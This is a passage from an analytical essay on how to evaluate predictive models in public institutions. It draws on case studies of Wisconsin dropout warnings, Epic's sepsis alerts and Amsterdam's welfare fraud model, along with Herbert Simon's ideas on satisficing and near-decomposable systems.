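De Unánue and Sobrino argue in their sixth thesis that a model only needs to be better than what the organisation does now, not perfect. They base this on Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people in complicated situations cannot find the best possible option and instead look for one that is good enough for their purposes. Simon called this satisficing.

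This standard is preferable to an ideal for two reasons. First, an office deciding whether to adopt a model has to choose between the model and its current practice. A tool that misses 30% of urgent cases is worth having if staff now miss half. Second, the ideal may change, because the best model for today's cases may no longer be the best once people have responded to it. As an example of this standard, De Unánue and Sobrino cite a 2018 project to reduce pretrial detention, in which Bauman and colleagues compared their model with the rule that court services already used to set priorities.

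The standard is too lenient when current practice is so bad that almost anything would beat it. Simon's decision-maker also stops at the first acceptable option, even though a cheaper one may be close by. An evaluator should therefore compare the system with a simple alternative as well as with current practice.

After an office adopts a model, it can still compare results with and without it by keeping its former practice for a randomised control group. De Unánue and Sobrino also reject this comparison, wrongly, on the ground that nobody can observe a world without the model after deployment. Without a control group, the office has to compare its new results with figures from an earlier year.

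### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a yearly prediction of how likely each pupil in the middle grades was to finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined these predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

The model ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of pupils it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. Its AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of accuracy, was 0.80. This means the model had an 80% chance of ranking a randomly chosen pupil who graduated above a randomly chosen pupil who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

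To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. The cut-off was 0.785, and the department labelled a pupil high-risk if the score plus a margin of about 0.03 was still below it. The Zacatecas office could make the same kind of comparison with files near the end of its list.

Among 1,888 pupils near the cutoff for the label, being labelled raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). A gain of 5 points would be large, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no gain, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many pupils. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cutoff, not to those at greatest risk. An earlier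 randomised trial of similar warnings in 73 schools, summarised by Perdomo and colleagues, found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

The uncertain result is hard to explain because nobody knows what the schools did with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score and did not systematically collect data on the help that pupils received. About two thirds of districts logged in to see the scores at least once a year, but there is no record of whether a counsellor then arranged tutoring or did nothing.

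The most damaging finding came from past data, without a live test. Perdomo and colleagues fitted two new models to the same data. One used everything available, including each pupil's test scores and absences, while the other used only school and district information, such as size and local incomes. They then compared the 11% of pupils that each model ranked most at risk. Of these pupils, 61% graduated in the full model's group and 68% in the school-level model's group. If help raises every listed pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, both lists lead to the same number of extra graduates, and the school-level list is much easier to produce.

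That conclusion assumes that pupils gain equally from tutoring, and there is little evidence that they do. Tutoring might do more for pupils who are nearly on course to graduate, which would favour the school-level list, or it might do more for those in the worst trouble. The school-level list also leaves out struggling pupils in good schools. Still, five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, so the state has little need of individual scores to decide where to start.

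A better model test would have shown how little the individual data added, if it had included the simpler model. It would also have caught a racial skew in the scores. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6. A school that worked through the list from the lowest score would therefore have reached white pupils before others at equal risk. No test on held-out data could have shown whether the warnings helped anyone graduate.

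### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it sent alerts for 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. By these figures, only about one in eight stays with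 an alert involved sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that just 7% of patients with sepsis were caught by the model after clinicians had missed them.

The results disagreed mainly because Epic defined sepsis using treatment and billing records, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A model that learns from treatment records can score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, and Epic's model even used antibiotics as an input. This was a failure of model testing that a better model test caught. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the same model.

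Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version performed better in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Still, with its threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or get far too many alerts.

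The model could also influence the label used to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs had deteriorated. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided this, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and couldn't switch them off. The researchers instead checked whether recorded sepsis became more common after the model changed. It did not, which suggests that the effect was small, although all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version.

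These figures don't measure whether alerts save lives. Many hospitals have only compared results before and after introducing alerts, which has the same weakness as the Polish colonoscopy study. An evidence review for AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, found 36 such studies of sepsis prediction and recognition without a separate comparison group, and only eight primary studies that qualified for full review.

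The best-known study of TREWS, a rival alert system, examined deaths. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the study concentrated on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the in-hospital death rate was about 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. But all these patients had alerts, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones rather than care with and without TREWS. Doctors may also confirm alerts sooner on quiet wards, where patients get better care for other reasons.

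Randomisation solves this problem. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, to usual care or to care with a visible flag from an early-warning model and a message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 without it, and the flagged group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The model was Epic's first version, which had performed badly in Michigan, so even a mediocre model can evidently help if a pharmacist is ready to act on it. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

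### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's city government knew about the childcare-benefits scandal and wanted to do better when it began work in 2019 on Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

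Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant and leaving out gender, nationality and age. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that experts re-investigated the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. This form of silent running revealed a serious bias against people with a non-Western nationality, whom the model was almost twice as likely to flag wrongly.

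The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. Their bias ran in the opposite direction from the model's, and they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Without this comparison, nobody would have known whether the model worsened an existing bias or introduced a new one.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave confirmed problems less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for cases without a problem. Most of the gap disappeared on the test data. From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model to screen every incoming application.

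In live use, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem stayed about the same. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

A better model test could have caught the excess of investigations. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of the people they screened. Suppose a model flags 70% of the cases that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't, figures invented for illustration. If half of all cases deserve it, 70% of the flags are correct. If only 7% do, the arithmetic is quite different:

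share of flags that are correct = (0.07 × 0.7) ÷ (0.07 × 0.7 + 0.93 × 0.3) ≈ 15%

A test on a realistic mix of applications would have revealed this before it affected any applicant, and Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could easily have fixed it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The mix of applicants may have changed, or investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. Three months of applications may also have been too few to measure the gaps between groups reliably. A longer silent run might have detected a change in the mix of applicants, but only live use could have exposed a change in how investigators judged cases.

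In the pilot, Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If the city had sent a random fifth of applications to caseworkers as before, it would have had a comparison group for both the bias and the number of investigations. After a successful trial, an office that always leaves a small random share of cases outside the model can check every year whether the benefit has lasted.

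In March 2022, the Participation Council, a city advisory body that includes welfare recipients, asked the city to stop Smart Check. The council considered the model a disproportionate response when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Perfect accuracy and a well-run trial would not have answered this objection, because it concerns whether the city should screen applicants this way at all.

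### Fairness across the whole pipeline

The reweighting in Amsterdam is one of many choices that go into building a data product, along with which past cases to use, how to fill gaps in the records and how often to retrain. De Unánue and Sobrino think engineers should search over all of these choices together. They argue that fairness and accuracy seem to conflict mainly because people examine one algorithm at a time, and that the conflict becomes small when the search covers the whole pipeline.

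A search over the whole pipeline includes every option in a narrower search, so the best available combination of fairness and accuracy can't get worse. Whether it gets much better is an empirical question. The main evidence comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), who found negligible trade-offs in several public-policy projects, including ones in education and housing safety. But their improvement in fairness came mostly from a single adjustment after fitting the model. They changed how many people they selected from each group to reach the same share of those in need in every group. Their result is good evidence that the trade-off can be small, but it doesn't show that searching the whole pipeline makes it small.

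A simpler explanation is that cases near a cut-off are similar. Suppose an office has to replace 20 of its 300 listed files with files from another group to make the list fair. If the files it removes have a 60% chance of finishing and the replacements have a 55% chance, the list loses one expected success out of 222. The loss would be larger if the replacements had to come from much further down the ranking.

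Black and colleagues (2023) have a different reason for examining the whole pipeline. They want to find where unfairness enters, for example through a biased label, and correct it there instead of adjusting the final list. Their paper is a research agenda, so it supports the approach but doesn't establish how well it works.

Correcting the Wisconsin scores would make the ranking of pupils both fairer and more accurate, because the scores understated white pupils' chances of graduating by more than other pupils'. Amsterdam's experience is less encouraging, because which group the model treated unfairly depended on the measure of fairness. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which made it unfair to non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch,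 so by that measure it was unfair to the Dutch.

The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Reweighting narrowed the gap on that measure but widened it on the other. It also increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group it was not meant to affect. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, no imperfect model can satisfy every common definition of fairness at once. De Unánue and Sobrino accept this, so their claim is most plausible for a trade-off between accuracy and one chosen measure of fairness.

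A wide search also makes it easier to mistake luck for quality. When 222 files out of 300 finish, the precision has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If an engineer tests 100 equally good pipelines on one list each, and their errors are independent, the best will appear about 6 points better than it is. Real pipelines share much of their data, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but measured gaps between small groups can be even less reliable. The engineer should test the winner again on later data that was not used in the search.

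### Tests of general-purpose models

A language model that millions of people use for different purposes has no single list, label or current practice for an evaluator to examine. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), a team led from Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating such models in three layers. The capability layer covers what the model produces, the human-interaction layer what happens to people who use it, and the systemic layer its effects on institutions and society. For false information, an evaluator would ask how often the model produces it, whether users believe it, and whether it harms public knowledge. They found that most existing tests covered only the capability layer.

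The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried a similar idea in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The pilot combined ordinary model tests with red-teaming, in which people try to make an application break its rules, and field testing, in which people use it as they normally would. The tasks were deliberately harmless, such as discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and giving travel advice. Field testing of this kind resembles a trial with operators. It can show that users receive bad travel advice and fail to notice, but evaluators would need a comparison group with guidebooks to find out whether users plan better trips with the application than with a guidebook.

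More realistic tasks can also change the result of a model test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports how six recent models performed on tasks from the research group's own work. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but on these tasks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An employer who relied on the index would have missed this difference. Epoch found that none of the six met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

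The tasks all came from one organisation, so another employer might find a different gap. Although the work was real, this was a test of the models' output. A model that scores 82% might save an analyst a day, or add two days to her work if its mistakes are hard to find. Epoch could measure the effect by letting its analysts use the model on a random half of their projects, then comparing the two halves on time taken and errors left in the finished reports.

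## What the wider frame costs, and when a narrower test is enough

In Zacatecas, engineers can test a new learning method on old files without involving prosecutors. The planned trial would take about seven and a half months to produce its last results. No office can wait that long for every change to its software, so it needs to know which questions it can answer by testing on old files.

### What model tests do well

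Sobrino and colleagues compared four learning methods on the same past dates. The random forest averaged 0.735 for precision at 300, compared with 0.691 for extra trees (a closely related method), 0.618 for logistic regression and 0.573 for a single decision tree. All four were tested on the same files, so none could score higher by having easier cases. To compare all four with ordinary practice in a trial, the office would need five groups of the planned 1,800 files each, or about 9,000 files.

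Anyone with the same data, code and good records should be able to repeat a model test and get the same numbers. When Amsterdam re-ran parts of its analysis of the welfare model for journalists, it couldn't reproduce the original split of cases into training and test data, according to Lighthouse Reports. The new results led to the same conclusions but didn't exactly match the published results.

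Model tests can catch defects before anyone is harmed, as Amsterdam's silent run did when it exposed the bias against non-Western applicants. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes a similar discovery at an Argentine university that wanted to predict which engineering students would drop out. Early versions of the model were very accurate because they used information from later in a student's career, which no adviser would have had at the time. Accuracy fell once the model used only what was known by each date, but the university could then act on its predictions.

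*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) helps explain why testing parts is efficient, using the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who can tell only whether the door opens needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. A model test works like a click, because engineers can learn that one part is right before the others are. But a click is useful only if the correct setting of one dial doesn't depend on the others. That condition failed in Peru, where the case-assignment algorithm displaced a useful habit among managers.

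### When the parts can be studied separately

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those within them. His example was a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose that two cubicles in the same room lose half of their temperature difference every hour, while two rooms lose 2% of theirs. After seven hours, less than 1% of the difference between the cubicles remains, but 87% of the difference between the rooms does. After a week, about 3% of the difference between the rooms remains.

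In the short run, then, each room's temperature changes almost independently of the others. In the long run the other rooms matter, but each only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) gave the mathematical basis for separating the two time scales when the links between parts are close to zero.

Simon expected formal organisations to have roughly this structure, because people usually deal more with others in their own department than with people elsewhere. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) connects this with the limits of human attention and memory: nobody can handle a complex problem whole, so organisations divide it into smaller ones.

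Paz takes the opposite view, that complex adaptive systems can't be decomposed. Yet his own study of engineering students relies on a division of this kind. It reasonably treats inflation and teachers' strikes as outside conditions that affect students but that no individual student affects.

The Zacatecas office is harder to divide because the model's predictions depend heavily on transfers between units, even though the intake unit looks self-contained. An evaluation of the intake unit alone would count the files that left but not track what happened to them.

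Simon's result also assumes that the walls stay the same, but people can change how strongly they respond to one another. A link that is weak on average can also be decisive on one occasion. For example, a court might have nothing to do with the list for three years and then suddenly forbid it.

### Measuring the strength and speed of feedback

The same reasoning can be turned into a check for a data product. Take again the office whose staff pace their work by a forecast, so that the average request takes 10 + εθ days. Here θ is the forecast and ε is the strength of the feedback. Now a new form adds one day of work to every request. An analyst who ignores the feedback will predict that requests take one day longer. But when the engineers retrain the model, the forecast goes up, and staff slow down a little more. If ε is between 0 and 1, the increase eventually settles at

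1 ÷ (1 − ε) days

and the analyst's estimate of one day misses a share ε of it.

| Feedback strength | Increase before retraining | After one retraining | In the long run | Share of the long-run increase missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 day | 1.05 days | 1.05 days | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1 day | 1.2 days | 1.25 days | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 day | 1.5 days | 2 days | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 day | 1.9 days | 10 days | 90% |

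The narrow estimate is good enough if the feedback is weak, or if somebody will test again before the feedback takes effect. With a feedback strength of 0.05, the analyst can ignore the feedback indefinitely unless a 5% error matters. Her estimate holds only until the first retraining if the strength is 0.5, and is far off after that.

The speed of feedback needs to be judged carefully, because one office can have both a fast loop and a slow one. Prosecutors in Zacatecas can change their habits much faster than the labels become final, so a good test result could be out of date long before anyone could tell from the labels.

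This check also helps with the serious objection that the system has no natural boundary, so a study that counted every connection would never end. For example, a prosecutor's caseload depends on the police, the police depend on the state budget, and the budget depends on the economy. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* adds that nobody can perceive the whole of society or keep all its feedback loops and delays in mind. This must apply to analysts too.

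But an analyst's boundary only has to include the connections that would change the answer to her question. The state budget determines how many prosecutors there are, but the weekly list has almost no effect on the budget, so she can take the budget as given. If she asks about defendants' rights instead of the backlog, she will need a different boundary. Two analysts with the same question and measurements should roughly agree on where the boundary goes, but the theory of complex adaptive systems is not enough by itself to produce that agreement. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's own position "pragmatic holism": researchers build a nearly independent theory for each level and further theories to connect the levels. For the Zacatecas list, that could mean one study of the model, another of how prosecutors read the list, and a third of how the two affect each other.

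### Separating one cause from another

Amsterdam's pilot shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure. The city said in the Dutch government's algorithm register, on Overheid.nl, that after the pilot it would decide whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. This was the right question, but Lighthouse Reports describes the drop in performance during the pilot as "difficult to attribute". Too much had changed at once since the silent run, including the model, the applicants and the consequences of an investigation.

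Some decisions don't require separating causes in a working institution, even if, as a critic could conclude, nobody can do so. A random comparison group would have shown the city whether the whole package was an improvement, though not why.

An office that does want to know why can test several measures at once. Suppose Zacatecas used three separate coin tosses for each file to decide whether it got priority, whether the prosecutor was prompted to telephone the victim, and whether a second lawyer looked at it. Of 3,600 files, about 1,800 would get each measure and 1,800 would not, so the office could estimate all three effects with the same number of files it would need to estimate one.

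To test whether priority works better together with the prompt, the office would need about four times as many files for a difference of the same size. That is 14,400 files, or 24 weeks of enrolment at 600 a week. De Unánue and Sobrino's system claim depends on how the parts of an office respond to one another, so evidence for it will be much harder to get than evidence that a list helps. Assigning individual files by coin toss also can't test changes that affect the whole office, such as a new target from the attorney general. For that, researchers need many offices, or one office over many years.

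### Late results and a quick workshop

Results that take months may describe a model the office has already replaced. The light workload partly offsets this drawback. The Zacatecas case system records how files end whether or not there is a trial, so nobody has to do much extra work for most of the seven and a half months.

Skipping the test in use can also be a false economy. Amsterdam spent a "vast amount of time and money" on its model, according to an account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. The live pilot took three months of a roughly four-year project. Skipping it would have saved little, and the city would have adopted a model that increased investigations.

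In *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka tried a much quicker way to look beyond the model. They wrote 11 cards, each describing a known problem, such as inconsistent data, extra work for staff or a tool whose aim doesn't match that of the staff. In a workshop, people who build, manage and use a tool discuss how likely and how serious each problem is in their own project, then plan what to do about the worst ones.

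The researchers tested the method with 26 practitioners at two English organisations. Ten people from a council's adult social services department got through all 11 cards in 105 minutes, using about 18 hours of staff time. Sixteen people from a network of primary care practices discussed only three cards in 47 minutes and never reached the planning stage. At that pace, all 11 cards would have taken nearly three hours.

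Some participants learned things they would not have learned from any accuracy test. One of the people responsible for the tool in the care network had never before met with the clinical team using it, and their criticisms surprised him. The council's director realised that expanding the programme would require far more work on data sharing than he had thought. Two of his colleagues later said they had discussed the planned remedies in other meetings.

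This is thin evidence that the method prevents failures. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers set out to learn what participants thought of the workshop, not whether the participants' tools worked better afterwards. They interviewed 11 people, only two of them from the care network and neither a frontline health worker. They also ran the sessions themselves, at organisations they had known for years. Participants disagreed about what "severity" meant. Some thought of the project's success and others of the organisation's reputation. Many found the ready-made list of remedies too restrictive. The researchers have revised the list but have not yet tried the new version in a workshop.

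A better test would be to hold the workshop before deployment at several sites, put the list of expected problems away, and compare it a year later with the problems that occurred. Even without that evidence, finding out that clinicians distrust a tool is worth 18 hours of staff time. The workshop cannot replace a trial, because participants can only guess how large an effect will be.

### Whether a data product can move

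De Unánue and Sobrino compare moving a model to another organisation with transplanting an organ without considering the recipient's immune system. Sobrino and colleagues are more careful about their own model, saying that other jurisdictions could not use it "without substantial adaptation" because their software, event categories and legal procedures differ, but that the method may transfer.

General-purpose models are the obvious counterexample. De Unánue and Sobrino reply that a model fine-tuned for one organisation, meaning trained further on that organisation's material, won't suit the next one, whose data, unusual cases, idea of success and resource limits will be different.

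This is a fair account of fine-tuning, but "not transferable" is wrong as a general claim about models, because an organisation can now often use the same model as everyone else and put its own rules and documents into the instructions. In a small example of this, Sethi, Martin and Klu (2025), in *SYMBIOSIS*, used written definitions and a few examples to guide Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in converting pictures of causal diagrams into structured data. They say that the assistant that discusses such diagrams with users could easily run on other language models.

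The claim is true of data products almost by definition, because De Unánue and Sobrino count the staff and the institution as part of the product, and no office can install another office's staff. A more useful question is which parts can move and how much local work the rest will take. The updated sepsis model's ranking of patients carried over from one health system to another, but its alert threshold did not. A hospital also can't learn from another hospital's accuracy figures whether alerts will lead to earlier treatment, because that depends on who answers them.

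De Unánue and Sobrino call their position "situated universalism". They argue that principles such as comparing a model with current practice apply everywhere, but that every application needs its own validation, much as doctors must validate a treatment in each population. Medicine is less strict in practice, because regulators often accept trials from abroad when they see no reason to expect a different response. An office could likewise run a short local test, look for reasons the tool might behave differently there, and hold a full trial only if it found some.

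The same approach partly answers the objection that system-level findings don't apply elsewhere. The 5-point drop in timely work that researchers measured in Peru probably wouldn't be the same in Mexico, but the finding gives anyone planning to automate case assignment a reason to ask what managers have been doing by hand.

### A backlog model that can be wrong

A theory in which everybody adapts to everybody else can explain any result after the event. Whether the list works or fails, the result can be put down to how well prosecutors adapted to it. System dynamics turns such explanations into equations. It describes a system as stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, the flows that fill or drain them, and the feedback and delays that connect them. Once the equations contain numbers, they give predictions that can be tested and found wrong.

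The Zacatecas backlog is a stock:

open files next month = open files now + new files − closed files − files resolved by other means

With the office's monthly averages, the change is 1,831 − 746 − 217, so 963 files leave and the backlog grows by 868.

Now suppose the engineers raise the model's precision from 0.74 to 0.84. Each weekly list of 300 then contains 30 more files that will finish, though fewer than 30 of them are new if some files stay on the list from week to week. Nothing in the equation need change, because those files might have been going to finish anyway, in which case the better list would not increase the number of files closed.

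The monthly counts cover the whole office, but the list covers only the intake unit, which counts a transferred file as "finalised" even though it stays in the office's backlog. To stop the backlog from growing, 90% more files would have to leave the office each month. If each weekly list added 12 finished files, as in the invented example of an accurate list that adds little, that would be about 52 a month. Even if all of them left the office, they would offset only 6% of the monthly growth.

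The calculation so far includes no feedback. A larger backlog might slow the office down, because staff lose time looking through old files. The table compares constant exits with a version in which every 1,000 extra open files reduce exits by an assumed 10 a month.

| Assumption | Growth after one year | Growth after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Exits stay at 963 a month | 10,400 files | 52,100 files |
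| Exits fall as the backlog grows | 11,000 files | 70,900 files |

The two versions differ by about 600 files after one year, which could easily be chance, and by almost 19,000 after five. The office could therefore test for the feedback, but it would have to wait years for a clear result.

The simplest version can already be tested against past records, and it fits them poorly. At 1,831 files a month, about 234,000 would have arrived in the 128 months from January 2014 to August 2024, which matches the total in the case system. But if the backlog had grown by 868 a month, there would be about 111,000 open files, and the office recorded only about 55,000 from earlier years. Files opened during 2024 could account for at most 15,000 of the difference, so more than 40,000 are unexplained. If some files were counted as both closed and resolved, the gap would be even bigger. Perhaps files also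 leave by routes that the averages omit, such as the courts or another jurisdiction. Until the gap is explained, 868 a month is a poor forecast of the backlog's growth, although the reason why better precision need not reduce the backlog still holds.

Paz's simulation of engineering students has passed an easier test. It reproduces the university's dropout rates and times to graduation, which he takes as evidence that its mechanisms are at least plausible. But he had calibrated the simulated students' decisions to observed behaviour, so a good match was likely. The simulation also predicts that better teaching should help much more if the university shortens its chains of prerequisite courses, and that removing barriers without helping unprepared students could keep them enrolled for longer without reducing dropout. The university could test both predictions by changing one programme before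 the others.

Few offices will build such models while they remain so hard to make. Sethi and colleagues blame specialised notation, the training it requires and proprietary software, and their assistant translates between the diagrams and ordinary language. They report a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.67 for a classifier that sorts research papers by development goal. These figures don't measure whether any of the system models predicts correctly. A tool like this will also make plausible but wrong models easier to build, so users will need to test their models on data that wasn't used to build them.

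### Between dogmatism and scepticism

People who distrust technology may see these difficulties as a reason to stop using predictive models, and enthusiasts may see them as a reason to stop worrying about institutions. In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) call these extremes sociotechnical scepticism and sociotechnical dogmatism. Sceptics believe that technology mainly causes harm and deepens injustice, while dogmatists believe that better technology is the only cure for society's inefficiencies. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that few people hold a pure form of either view.

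Watson and colleagues defend a position between the two, sociotechnical pragmatism, which judges a system by how well it serves a stated aim in a particular setting, compared with the real alternatives. The alternative to an algorithm is often a bureaucracy with crude categories rather than a wise official with plenty of time. They cite work by Johnson and Zhang on housing vouchers and school funding, where fixed categories treat people with different levels of need alike. They also praise the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 for requiring organisations to describe their existing decision process before automating it. This requirement is close to De Unánue and Sobrino's demand for a baseline.

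Watson and colleagues go too far when they say that the components of a sociotechnical system can't be analysed in isolation. Near-decomposable systems, whose parts interact only weakly, are an exception. Another counterexample is a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues of models that make predictions about individuals, which Watson and colleagues admire because it examines one type of system and judges it on its own terms. They also call it nonsensical to oppose AI "on principle", though they accept opposition to unethical uses. They would therefore accept the objection from Amsterdam's Participation Council, which opposed screening applicants because it thought the problem was too rare to justify the screening.

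Pragmatism is a sensible attitude, but it doesn't tell an analyst how much of the setting to study.

### Choosing how much to include

A workable approach is to test the model first, then add a person, an office or a rule to the study only if its response to the model's output could, before the next planned test, change the decision that the evaluation is meant to inform. The study should also include weak or rare links that could cause serious, irreversible harm, even when they don't meet this condition.

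For protein-structure prediction, the model test is usually enough. A protein folds the same way whatever a computer predicts, so the feedback strength is zero, and a laboratory can compare the prediction with a measured structure. De Unánue and Sobrino exempt the whole field from their theses for this reason, but it would be better to exempt only the question of whether a predicted structure is correct. If a drug company wants to know whether the predictions help it find medicines faster, its test has to include the chemists who choose what to work on and compare the results with those from the way they chose before.

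Feedback in spam filtering is strong and fast, because senders reword their messages as soon as the old ones stop getting through. A test on last year's mail would therefore be a poor guide to how the filter will perform next week. The evaluation can still be fairly small, using recent messages, user reports, and a manually checked random sample of blocked mail, since users rarely complain about messages they never saw. Most mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, so the provider can correct the filter every day without studying how its own managers behave. Mistakes can be more serious for a hospital that filters messages from patients, so it should also find out what happens when an urgent one goes missing.

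A benefits-fraud score needs a much wider evaluation. Caseworkers may defer to the score, investigators may judge a flagged family more harshly, and applicants may stop applying. A wrong decision can leave a family in debt for years, so the evaluation has to include the rules for reclaiming money and the appeals process, even if few people appeal. The authority should first decide whether it should screen applicants at all, because no measurement will settle that. It should then test the model on a realistic mix of old applications, run it on new ones without showing anyone the scores, and, once it goes live, have caseworkers decide a random share of cases without it. Unemployment also affects who applies for benefits, but the score doesn't affect unemployment, so the authority can record the unemployment rate and leave the labour market out of the study.
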